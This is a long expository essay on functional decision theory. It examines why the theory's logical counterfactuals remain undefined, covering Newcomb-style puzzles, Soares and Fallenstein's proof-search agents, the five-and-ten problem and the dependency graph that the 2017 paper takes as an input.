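# Functional decision theory and its undefined logical counterfactuals

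## Functional decision theory and the counterfactual it needs

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice on which a person should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for the two theories that philosophers mostly argue over, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). According to CDT, one should choose the act that would cause the best consequences, while EDT recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed.

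FDT's forerunners include the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong in 2009. FDT reached an academic journal with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

In most situations the three theories agree, because an act causes most of what correlates with it. They disagree when someone has predicted the act, or when someone else reasons exactly as the agent does.

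### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and she has since left.

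A follower of CDT takes both boxes. If box B is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, because nothing the agent does now can cause the contents to change. The predictor has usually foreseen this reasoning, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

A follower of EDT takes one box. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would think it 99% likely that the box was full, which is worth $990,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would put that chance at 1%, and her expected winnings would be $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger sum at one point and $990,000 at another. The lower figure is right, and the choice comes out the same.)

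A follower of FDT also takes one box and does the same two calculations, but for a different reason. The predictor worked out what her decision procedure would output. So when she supposes that the procedure outputs something else, she also supposes that the prediction was different.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which involves no predictor, an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason alike. The CDT agent defects, since her choice has no effect on her twin and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The EDT agent cooperates, since her cooperating is evidence that her twin cooperates too. The FDT agent cooperates because the same reasoning produces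 both choices, and she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

FDT and EDT agree on the cases so far, but they differ on the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The CDT agent smokes. The FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused, since it requires agents who do not know their own desires, and they advise philosophers to abandon it.

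The same contrast appears in a case without the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile essay on the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog (2026), describes a Newcomb predictor who only checks whether the agent once had a professor who two-boxed. An FDT agent takes both boxes against that predictor, however good the predictor's track record, because the prediction is correlated with the agent's reasoning but doesn't depend on it.

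### A function has only one output

A mathematical function pairs each input with a fixed output. Addition, for example, pairs the inputs 6288 and 1048 with the output 7336. A decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as input and outputs an action. On this view, the agent's brain is the physical machinery that computes the decision function, roughly as a pocket calculator computes addition.

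Yudkowsky and Soares call two processes subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, so that both would differ if the function's output differed. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although no signal passes between them. Subjunctive dependence is narrower than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

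Under that definition, the agent decides by comparing what would follow if her decision function output "one-box" with what would follow if it output "two-box". One of these suppositions is mathematically false. It is easy to imagine a calculator displaying 3159 when someone keys in 6288 + 1048, for example because a cosmic ray hits the circuit, but the sum itself cannot be 3159 in any possible world. The decision function is like the sum. If its output on this agent's beliefs, goals and observations is "one-box", then that is its output in every possible world, though she does not know this before she decides.

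A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical or logical fact were different. Philosophers call this a counterpossible. An FDT agent needs a logical counterfactual for every option she rejects, so she needs at least one whenever she has a choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking "what if I decided by a different function?" People do change their methods, so this question supposes something possible, but the predictor studied the function that the agent actually uses. If she only imagines running some other function, the prediction stays the same, and she loses the link between her choice and the box. To restore the link, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as though it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

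### Why the usual tools fail

Classical logic doesn't help with such a supposition, because a contradiction implies every sentence. For example, suppose that 6288 + 1048 = 3159. The ordinary rules of arithmetic still give 7336, so 3159 = 7336. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 0 = 4177, and dividing by 4177 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by a million then gives 0 = 1,000,000, which implies that an empty box contains $1,000,000.

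The same thing can happen to an agent who supposes that her function outputs "two-box" when she can work out that it outputs "one-box". She can validly derive both that box B is empty and that it is full, so she has no basis for ranking her options. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified FDT, describes the general problem. An agent takes only one decision, so all but one of her analyses start from a false premise, and any of those will reach a contradiction if she continues it far enough.

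Ordinary counterfactuals, such as "if I had dropped the glass, it would have broken", do not explode in this way. On Lewis's standard account, this one is true if the glass breaks in the possible worlds most like ours in which I drop it. A mathematical falsehood is true in no possible world, so on this account every counterfactual with an impossible premise is true by default. That includes both "if the function had output two-box, box B would have been full" and "if the function had output two-box, box B would have been empty".

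Martín Soto illustrates the problem with an example in a 2023 draft, which a commenter quotes under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. To find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed the other way, one can give her decision procedure a different observation and see how it responds. This scenario is consistent, even though it did not happen. Suppose instead that the "coin" is whether some digit of pi is even. One can tell the agent that it is even, but she may compute the digit in her head and discover that it is odd. To keep the scenario consistent, one would have to alter that part of her thinking too, and Soto finds no principled way to identify which part of a computation that is.

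Probability theory seems more promising, since people have degrees of belief about mathematics they have not worked out, but it leaves probabilities conditional on a logical falsehood undefined. The probability of B given A is the probability of A and B divided by the probability of A. In the standard theory a logical falsehood has probability zero, so if A is false as a matter of logic, the fraction is zero over zero. EDT has the same problem. An agent who is certain that she will one-box cannot calculate her expected payoff given that she two-boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this difficulty. In their simplest illustration, an EDT agent who is certain that she will take $1 cannot consider taking the $100 beside it.

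However, an agent who has not finished reasoning does not yet know what her function outputs. She can give each output a probability above zero, and then the fraction is defined. But a defined number can still be useless for choosing, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with another case, against EDT. An agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had struck her and that she was $900 down. So an agent following EDT takes the $1, which is absurd even though every probability in the calculation is well defined.

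Bentham's Bulldog raises a further difficulty about correlations. Suppose that a gene is correlated with two-boxing and the predictor checks only for the gene. An agent who learned that her function outputs "one-box" would become more confident that she lacked the gene, and so that the box was full. If FDT meant choosing by what one would expect on learning the function's output, it would tell her to one-box here and to abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which is the behaviour FDT was supposed to avoid. The objection seems right against this reading of FDT, because conditional probability keeps every correlation and FDT needs something that keeps only some of them.

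A usable logical counterfactual has to change the function's output and "all and only those things that subjunctively depend on" that output. The predictor's forecast must therefore change, while the gene and the rest of arithmetic stay fixed. Without fixed arithmetic, the agent could not tell a payoff of a million dollars from a payoff of nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares did not define an operation that does this. In 2017 they instead gave the agent a diagram of what depends on what.

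### Verdicts, criterion, completeness

People arguing about FDT tend to conflate three claims that one could accept or reject separately. The first, about verdicts, is that one-boxing, cooperating with the twin and smoking are the right answers. The second, about the criterion, is that what *makes* a choice rational is that it is the best output for one's decision function to have. The third, about completeness, is that the theory determines what to do in a situation, given a description of it.

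FDT's verdicts are also disputed, most sharply in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An FDT agent sees the million dollars in one box and still leaves the $1,000 in the other. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) holds that the rational choice is to take both, since that guarantees $1,000 more, and that the agents who end up rich are the irrational ones. Even a perfect theory of logical counterfactuals would not answer this objection.

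One can accept FDT's verdicts without accepting its criterion. EDT agrees with FDT about Newcomb's problem and the twin case, but for different reasons. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps all of FDT's recommendations but treats them as a promise to act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act beforehand. It allows that keeping the promise may be irrational. As the paper notes in a footnote, even this version needs correct counterfactuals, for instance when the other party is similar but not identical to the agent.

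The impossible supposition is a problem for FDT's completeness. The 99% in Newcomb's problem describes choices that people really made. To value two-boxing at $11,000, the FDT agent needs a different number, the probability that box B would be full if her function had an output that it cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares put this at 1%, which is the natural choice, but they build it into their model of the problem rather than derive it from a theory of such suppositions. The step is easier to grant with an exact twin, because both twins run the same function, and whatever it means for its output to differ, it differs in both rooms. A predictor who is merely reliable presumably runs some other procedure that resembles the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is no fact about whether that procedure would change as well, and concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem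 unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. This is a fair complaint against the puzzle as people usually state it, because "right 99% of the time" doesn't specify how the predictor works.

The same essay also attacks FDT's recommendations as wildly implausible. This is hard to reconcile with its charge that FDT is undefined, since a theory that makes no recommendations can't make implausible ones, though the essay does say that FDT "supposedly" gives these judgments. Others treat the two questions separately. Alexander Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts on the standard puzzles for the sake of discussion and examines only the counterfactuals. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that the theory as stated is undefined at this point and counts that among its "failures of formulation,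 not of the underlying idea".

FDT could have the right criterion even though the theory is incomplete. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Bentham's Bulldog essay granted that nobody knows how one should construct a diagram of logical dependence, but replied that almost the same is true of the causal diagrams on which some versions of CDT rely. Still, the gap weakens the main argument that Yudkowsky and Soares give for their criterion, which is that FDT agents get more of what they want. We can say that FDT agents get the million dollars only if we already know that FDT yields one-boxing, and it yields one-boxing only after someone has specified what the prediction would have been if the function's output had been different.

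## Two attempts to define the counterfactual in 2015

Soares had tried to supply that specification before he and Yudkowsky wrote the FDT paper. He and Benja Fallenstein, a colleague at MIRI, wrote *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a short paper for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. It describes two methods and finds serious faults in both. Their longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, covers the same methods in more detail. MIRI first released it in 2014 as a technical report on its research agenda, and it came out again in 2015.

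Both papers try to define the best action available, given a full description of an environment and of an agent inside it. The definition doesn't have to be something a computer could ever run. The motivation is the design of advanced AI systems. Both papers argue that nobody should be very confident in a practical method for finding the best decision if nobody can say in theory what the best decision is.

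Soares and Fallenstein try to define updateless decision theory (UDT), which needs the same counterfactual as FDT. They write that, to their knowledge, no formal method of evaluating impossible suppositions is yet suitable for decision theory. In the introduction to the longer paper, they write that decision theory needs a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning, and "that theory does not yet exist".

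They do think that some of these suppositions make sense. If P were equal to NP, computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and it seems right to say that the encryption protecting the internet would fail. This would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. But the supposition would then contradict the proof, and a contradiction implies everything, so formal logic gives no reason to prefer this conclusion to any other.

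### A node for the algorithm

The first method adapts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which can also express CDT precisely. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, such a diagram has a node each for the agent's action, the opponent's action and the agent's payoff, with an arrow from each action to the payoff. A CDT agent evaluates cooperation by cutting any arrows into its own action node, setting that node to "cooperate" and working out the effects. No arrow runs from its action to its opponent's, so the probability that the opponent cooperates does not change.

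Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. For the CDT agent, defecting is then always better by 1.

The graphical version of UDT adds a node for the algorithm that both players run, with arrows to both actions. The agent intervenes on this node. If it sets the algorithm's output to "cooperate", both players cooperate and the payoff is 2. If it sets the output to "defect", both defect and the payoff is 1, so the agent cooperates. In any other problem, it also tries each action in the algorithm's node, lets the change spread through the diagram, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

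This requires a diagram, and Soares and Fallenstein see drawing it as the first of two obstacles. A sufficiently accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons, and someone has to decide which of their processes implement the agent's algorithm. That person also needs a way to recognise a copy written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled by a programmer. CDT has a milder form of this problem because it needs a single node for the agent's action, but Soares and Fallenstein consider the UDT diagram significantly harder to construct.

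Finding every exact copy would not be enough either. They imagine an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite the rest of the time. In the diagram they want, the opponent's action depends on the agent's algorithm and on a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But if the diagram leaves out the arrow from the algorithm to the opponent because the opponent is not a copy, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. The recommendation depends on whether the diagram includes that arrow, and the theory has no rule for when to include it.

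The second obstacle is determining how a change should spread through the diagram once it exists. If the opponent's program refers to the agent's, as the 80% program does, a change to the agent's output clearly affects the opponent's program. Other programs are only correlated with the agent's, or act on an imperfect model of it, and Soares and Fallenstein do not know how the change should affect them. The predictor in Newcomb's problem may well be one of these programs. In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog objected that FDT has no answer when the predictor is merely reliable. Soares had raised the underlying question about his own approach more than ten years earlier.

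### Searching for proofs

The environment is something like an algorithm that contains the agent and computes its payoff. Given a general account of what "this algorithm outputs this action" would imply about every other algorithm, one could apply it directly to the environment, without the diagram. The second method therefore relies on mathematical proof. It develops an idea from Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 LessWrong post *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, which describes an agent that reads its own source code and that of its world.

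The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form "if my algorithm outputs this action, the outcome is that". PA is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can also encode claims about what programs output. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn for a PA proof that the action leads to exactly that outcome. It takes the first action for which such a proof exists.

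Against its twin, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields a payoff of 3. No such proof exists for cooperating, or for defecting, because the twin would defect as well. The agent then looks for a proof of a payoff of 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because it in effect locates them by following a proof about what its action leads to. In one example from the longer paper, a blackmailer has the agent's source code and threatens to release a destructive computer virus. Paying to stop the virus would cost the agent $100 million, and refusing after its release would cost $150 million. However, the blackmailer releases it only after becoming confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome is to lose nothing, and there is a proof that refusing leads to it, since the program the blackmailer studies would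 refuse too.

Soares and Fallenstein list several drawbacks of the method. To know that no proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. They accept this because they want only a definition. But the method also works poorly when outcomes depend on chance, and when PA is too weak to settle the question, which can happen if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

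Even an agent that finds all the proofs can do badly. They describe a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the other player is a powerful predictor writes 9. The proof-searching agent foresees this and writes 1.

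The word "if" raises a more basic doubt. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent will take only one action, so every such sentence about the other actions is true, whatever outcome it names. Slepnev thought in 2010 that this did no harm. The sentence on which the agent acts must be correct, because the agent makes its premise true by acting. And if the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action yields any payoff, however high. It would then take that action, so a false statement would be provable in arithmetic.

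A reader replied under the 2010 post that this argument shows only that the sentence about the chosen action is true. Suppose an agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and that action 2 yields 1,000. It will take action 2 and receive 1,000, but this doesn't show what action 1 would have yielded. The reader also described an agent that estimates probabilities instead of finding proofs. This agent would get 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. It is 99% confident in each of two sentences, that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. It takes action 2, and both sentences turn out to be true, the first because the agent did not take action 1.

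### Five dollars or ten

That case is an early form of what people at MIRI came to call the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein explains it by that name in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop. Benson-Tilsen (2014) sets out the derivation in *UDT with Known Search Order*, a MIRI report that Soares and Fallenstein cite in both papers.

An agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows the rules and its own source code. For each option, it searches for a proof of what the option yields and records the first result it finds. It then takes the option with the higher recorded yield. There are straightforward proofs that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $10. If the agent finds these proofs first, it takes the $10.

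The danger is a spurious proof that an action has a bad result. The proof is valid, but only because the agent provably does not take the action. The agent can reason as follows.

1. Taking the $5 yields $5, by the rules of the game.
2. Suppose that there is a proof that I take the $5.
3. Then there is also a proof that I do not take the $10. So there is a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0", because a sentence with a false premise is true.
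4. My search reaches that proof before it reaches any proof that the $10 yields $10. I therefore record $0 for the $10 and stop looking.
5. $5 is more than $0, so I take the $5.

The agent has now shown that if there is a proof that it takes the $5, then it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that a sentence is true provided that it is provable, then PA proves the sentence itself. So PA proves that the agent takes the $5, without relying on the supposition in step 2. Assuming that PA proves only truths, the agent does take it.

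Every step of the argument is valid. The agent never discovers that "the $10 yields $0" was a mistake, because the statement is true, in formal logic, of an agent who leaves the $10 on the table.

The argument needs one special assumption in step 4, which is that the agent knows enough about the order in which it searches to infer "I will find that proof first" from "a proof exists". Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent can't always make such inferences. If it could, the same reasoning would let it prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

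*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) begins with a case where the proof search is perverse. An agent receives a proof from a helper program and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The helper searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. If this statement is provable, the helper finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the agent gets 5.

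But Slepnev warned that the same thing could happen by accident. If the world has to perform a long computation before it pays out the 10, a genuine proof about that payment has to follow the computation and will also be long, whereas a spurious proof can skip it. A designer might reasonably have the agent try actions with short proofs first, and that agent may then take the 5.

### Repairs and what they cost

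Slepnev's 2010 agent considered only proofs up to a maximum length. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev criticised this limit as arbitrary because one can't derive it from the problem the agent faces.

The 2011 post offers a better repair, which Slepnev had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether there is a proof that it will *not* take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev and Nesov called this playing chicken with the universe. Any proof that the agent leaves the $10 would cause it to take the $10, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, and without it there can be no spurious proof about the $10 either. The agent finds the two genuine proofs and takes the $10.

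This repair also needs an oracle, and it has other problems. Benson-Tilsen observes that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule. The rule does not carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but on one leading approach this might only raise the probability of such actions to an infinitesimal.

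Soares and Fallenstein's agent has no chicken rule. It starts with the best outcome, and that has the same effect. Suppose that there were a proof that the agent leaves the $10. Then there would also be a proof that taking the $10 yields the best outcome on the list, since a false premise implies anything. The agent looks for proofs of the best outcome first, so it would either take the $10, which contradicts the original proof, or take some other action that provably leads to the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem no other action does, so it takes the $10. A spurious proof is dangerous when it makes the rejected option look worthless, and here it could only make that option look ideal. (The authors credit this result to the consistency of PA. It needs the somewhat stronger assumption that PA proves nothing false, which is the one Benson-Tilsen makes.)

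Benson-Tilsen proved that, for simple agents of this kind, starting with the best possible outcome for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best result. Benson-Tilsen calls this "some small evidence" that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs may have to limit what it knows about itself in a similar way.

Fallenstein considered a different approach, in which an agent takes any action that provably reaches a fixed target, such as at least $7. The agent would rely only on a sentence about the action it actually takes, so a spurious proof about the other action could not mislead it. But it would no longer look for the best action, and with a target of $5 it might take the $5. Fallenstein also showed that the problem returns if the agent makes even one comparison. An agent that takes the $10 by default, and switches only if it can prove that the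 $5 is better, may prove that the $10 yields $1 and take the $5.

Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed further repairs. One repair gave the agent a tiny probability of acting at random, so that no action would be provably ruled out. Someone replied that all copies of the agent would then have to share random events, which is unrealistic in a prisoner's dilemma. Another repair discarded "if P then Q" whenever the shortest way to prove it is to refute P. This criterion fails if someone adjusts the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Slepnev conceded that "we can't say exactly what makes a 'silly' counterfactual different from a 'serious' one".

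Playing chicken and searching from the best outcome down both leave that question open. They work because the agent's own choice depends on what it proves, so they don't help judge another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with three actions, High, Med and Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1. The program to be judged always outputs Low. There is a proof that it does not output Med, and therefore a proof that if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it returns Med as the best action available to the program.

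A person reading the rules would say that Med yields 2. In the longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question makes sense for such a simple program, and ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. That seems a weak defence, because the description of the environment specifies the payoff of each action, however simple the program is. The proof search can lead an agent to the right choice, but it does not define what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Soares and Fallenstein come close to saying this when they write that logical implication may not be the right way to formalise these counterfactuals.

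### What Soares knew before 2017

Soares and Fallenstein saw that a version of UDT for settings with chance would have to condition on outputs with probability zero, a problem they had already criticized in EDT. The longer paper also contains an early version of the cosmic-ray argument, so Soares knew by then that making the probabilities slightly larger than zero would not solve the problem.

If a deterministic algorithm breaks the laws of logic by outputting something else, they ask, which laws does it break, and what happens to other logical statements? They add: "It is not clear that these questions are meaningful". Nor do they take it for granted that a satisfactory general method exists. They hope for help from a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning degrees of belief in mathematical claims that one has neither proved nor refuted, but at the time there was no satisfactory theory of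 that either. (MIRI's best-known result on the subject, logical induction, came in 2016.)

The longer paper also discusses what to do if the problem is too hard. One option is to let an AI system work out which decision theory humans would have wanted with more time to think. The paper expresses doubt that the decision theory of the day was good enough even to hand over that task safely. MIRI's overall research plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), lists the theory of counterfactuals among the open technical problems and states that "counterfactual reasoning is not well understood". It too raises the questions of what counts as a copy and how to treat an opponent who matches the agent only 98% of the time.

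Both papers nevertheless end by expressing optimism that more research could bring significant progress, and the longer one calls many of the open problems "concrete and approachable". They base this optimism on UDT's handling of cases where CDT and EDT fail, and on the new ideas that had come from working with concrete algorithms. These are reasons to think the project worthwhile, but they give little indication of how anyone would find the missing definition.

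The diagram that Yudkowsky and Soares gave the FDT agent in 2017 belongs to the first of the two methods. Soares had already written that nobody knew how to construct such a diagram or how a change should spread through it, and that there might be no satisfactory theory to find. Yudkowsky was not an author of either earlier paper, so they are direct evidence only about Soares. But they rule out the explanation that the FDT paper left the counterfactual undefined because nobody had noticed the problem. If the FDT paper oversold the theory, the fault lies in how it presented a problem that Soares had already described in two papers.

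## What the 2017 paper claimed and what it left as an input

Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. In the revised text, they make some claims very confidently and are very frank about what is missing.

In their overview, Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as an entirely new theory that gets agents more of what they want, and does so more reliably than CDT or EDT. They write that it needs no "ad-hoc adjustments for each new decision problem" and credit it with "theoretical elegance, practical feasibility, and philosophical plausibility". They conclude that FDT "may be the correct normative theory of rational choice" and write that they know of no fair dilemma in which it systematically does worse than a rival. They expect any better theory to extend FDT's approach rather than return to the methods of CDT or EDT.

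Yudkowsky and Soares also call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time", and they concede that their formula for FDT rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than the formula for CDT. Working out how an agent could learn what depends on her decision function is, they write, "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They don't know whether FDT is the best possible decision theory, or even how to define "best" formally.

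Yudkowsky and Soares return to the gap several times in the paper, including in the conclusion, but someone who reads only the abstract and the overview could easily miss it. In the abstract, they say they will define FDT and don't mention that anything is missing. In the overview, they say they will discuss "open problems", without naming them, and credit FDT with "a new normative account of counterfactual reasoning". Two sections later, they write that they have no satisfying account of how to do the counterfactual reasoning that FDT requires. These statements are compatible if the "normative account" covers only which counterfactuals an agent should consult, and not how she should evaluate them, but few readers would guess that from the overview.

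### The operator they wanted and the graph they used

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a formula that fits EDT, CDT and FDT. For each available action, the agent imagines what the world would be like if she took it. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability in that imagined world, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The three theories differ only in how she should construct the imagined world, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a "hypothetical". They treat hypotheticals as tools, like notes on scratch paper, so an agent can use one without believing that any such world exists. This means they don't have to say whether impossible worlds exist, but the agent still needs a rule for what to put in the hypothetical.

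An agent using EDT conditions her beliefs on her action. CDT instead uses Pearl's "do" operation on causal diagrams, in which the agent sets the variable for her action and recalculates only the variables downstream of it.

For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation called "true". It would take any logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. One could use it to ask, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are famous unproved claims about prime numbers.) With such an operation, FDT would need only the agent's beliefs P and her observations x:

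FDT*(P, x) = the action a that maximises E( V | true( FDT(P, x) = a ) )

Here V is the agent's payoff, and E is its expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares then write that "it's not clear how to define" the operation but that, fortunately, they don't have to. CDT takes a causal diagram as given, so FDT can take a broader diagram as given. This is the dependency graph, G, which specifies how changing a logical fact would affect everything else. With G as an extra input, they can reuse Pearl's operation, and this gives their official definition of FDT, equation (4):

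FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

The expression FDT(P, G, x) on the right is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of her own decision procedure. She sets it to each action in turn. This looks circular, because the model has to contain a variable whose name depends on the model. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to construct things that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. The agent also doesn't need to know the variable's value before she decides.

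A CDT agent updates her beliefs on what she sees and then evaluates her actions, whereas in Equation (4) an FDT agent's observation changes which variable she sets. If she sees a full box, she sets the variable for her procedure's output on seeing a full box.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some supporters of FDT hope to do without the graph by conditioning the agent's beliefs on the logical sentence "my function outputs a", which would give an evidential version of FDT. Nobody had a formal definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical sentences, so the paper requires the graph "for the purposes of this paper". The graph is therefore a placeholder for a theory that Yudkowsky and Soares hoped someone would find.

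Anyone who has P, G and x can use Equation (4) to calculate the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT yields "a concrete step-by-step procedure" once someone provides a theory of how the universe would differ if the function had different outputs. The formula still requires logical counterfactuals, because every arrow that leads out of the decision function's variable represents one that somebody evaluated before the calculation began.

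### How much the graph decides

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their formulas to three imaginary agents. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona's graph has one arrow from her decision function to her act and another to the predictor's prediction. The prediction, which is accurate with probability 0.99, determines whether box B is full.

The probability of a full box is 0.99 if Fiona sets her function's output to "one-box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two-box". Eve uses the same numbers, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, and Fiona takes one box.

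Fiona can follow this reasoning herself, which makes her almost certain that she will one-box and so about 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why she still doesn't take the extra $1,000. When she considers two-boxing, she imagines her function having a different output, and her graph implies that the box would then probably be empty. They compare this to expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. The value she assigns to two-boxing therefore depends on the graph, not on her actual confidence that the box is full.

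Let d be the probability of a full box given the output "one-box" minus the probability given the output "two-box". One-boxing raises the expected payoff from box B by d × $1,000,000 but gives up the $1,000 in box A, so it is better only if d is greater than 0.001.

In Fiona's graph, d is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and one-boxing wins by $979,000. If we delete the arrow from her function to the prediction, d is 0 and two-boxing wins by $1,000, however likely she thinks it is that the box is full. Fiona then agrees with Carl, although the predictor's record hasn't changed. Equation (4) works equally well with either graph, so it can't be used to choose between them.

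Because the threshold is low, FDT's defenders can recommend one-boxing without knowing d precisely. For example, suppose the predictor simulates some agents and judges the others by facts about their education, which don't depend on their decision functions. Suppose also that she is right 99% of the time with either method, and that the agent can't tell which method she used. Then d is 0.98 times the share of agents she simulates, and one-boxing is better even if she simulates only one agent in 900.

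But the threshold is low only because one prize is a thousand times larger than the other. If box A held $500,000, d would have to exceed 0.5. The agent would then need to know whether a predictor with a rough model of her would probably have changed the prediction, and she couldn't learn that from a record of 99% accuracy.

Yudkowsky and Soares include a blackmail case that comes very close to such a threshold. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. In Fiona's hypotheticals, if she pays, the blackmailer always targets her, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, the blackmailer targets her only by mistake. When mistakes happen 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses, even after the blackmail arrives. When they happen 0.11% of the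 time, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so she pays. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, presumably a misprint for 0.11%, since refusing would otherwise cost only $110.) A change of 0.02 percentage points in a hypothetical error rate therefore reverses her decision. Whatever she does, one of her two hypotheticals describes an output that her function does not have.

The smoking lesion problem shows the importance of the graph even more clearly. The 2017 paper constructs it from Newcomb's problem by renaming the variables. One-boxing becomes refraining from smoking, a full box becomes being alive, and the probabilities stay the same. Eve can reuse her beliefs and Carl can reuse his causal graph, but Fiona needs a new graph, with an arrow from her decision function to her act but none to the cancer. If d is now the difference refraining makes to her chance of survival, d falls from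 0.98 to 0, and she smokes.

(The full calculation is slightly more complicated. People with the lesion enjoy smoking and people without it mildly dislike it, so Fiona could be running either of two decision functions, and she doesn't know which. Smoking comes out ahead by $1,000 multiplied by the probability that she has the lesion.)

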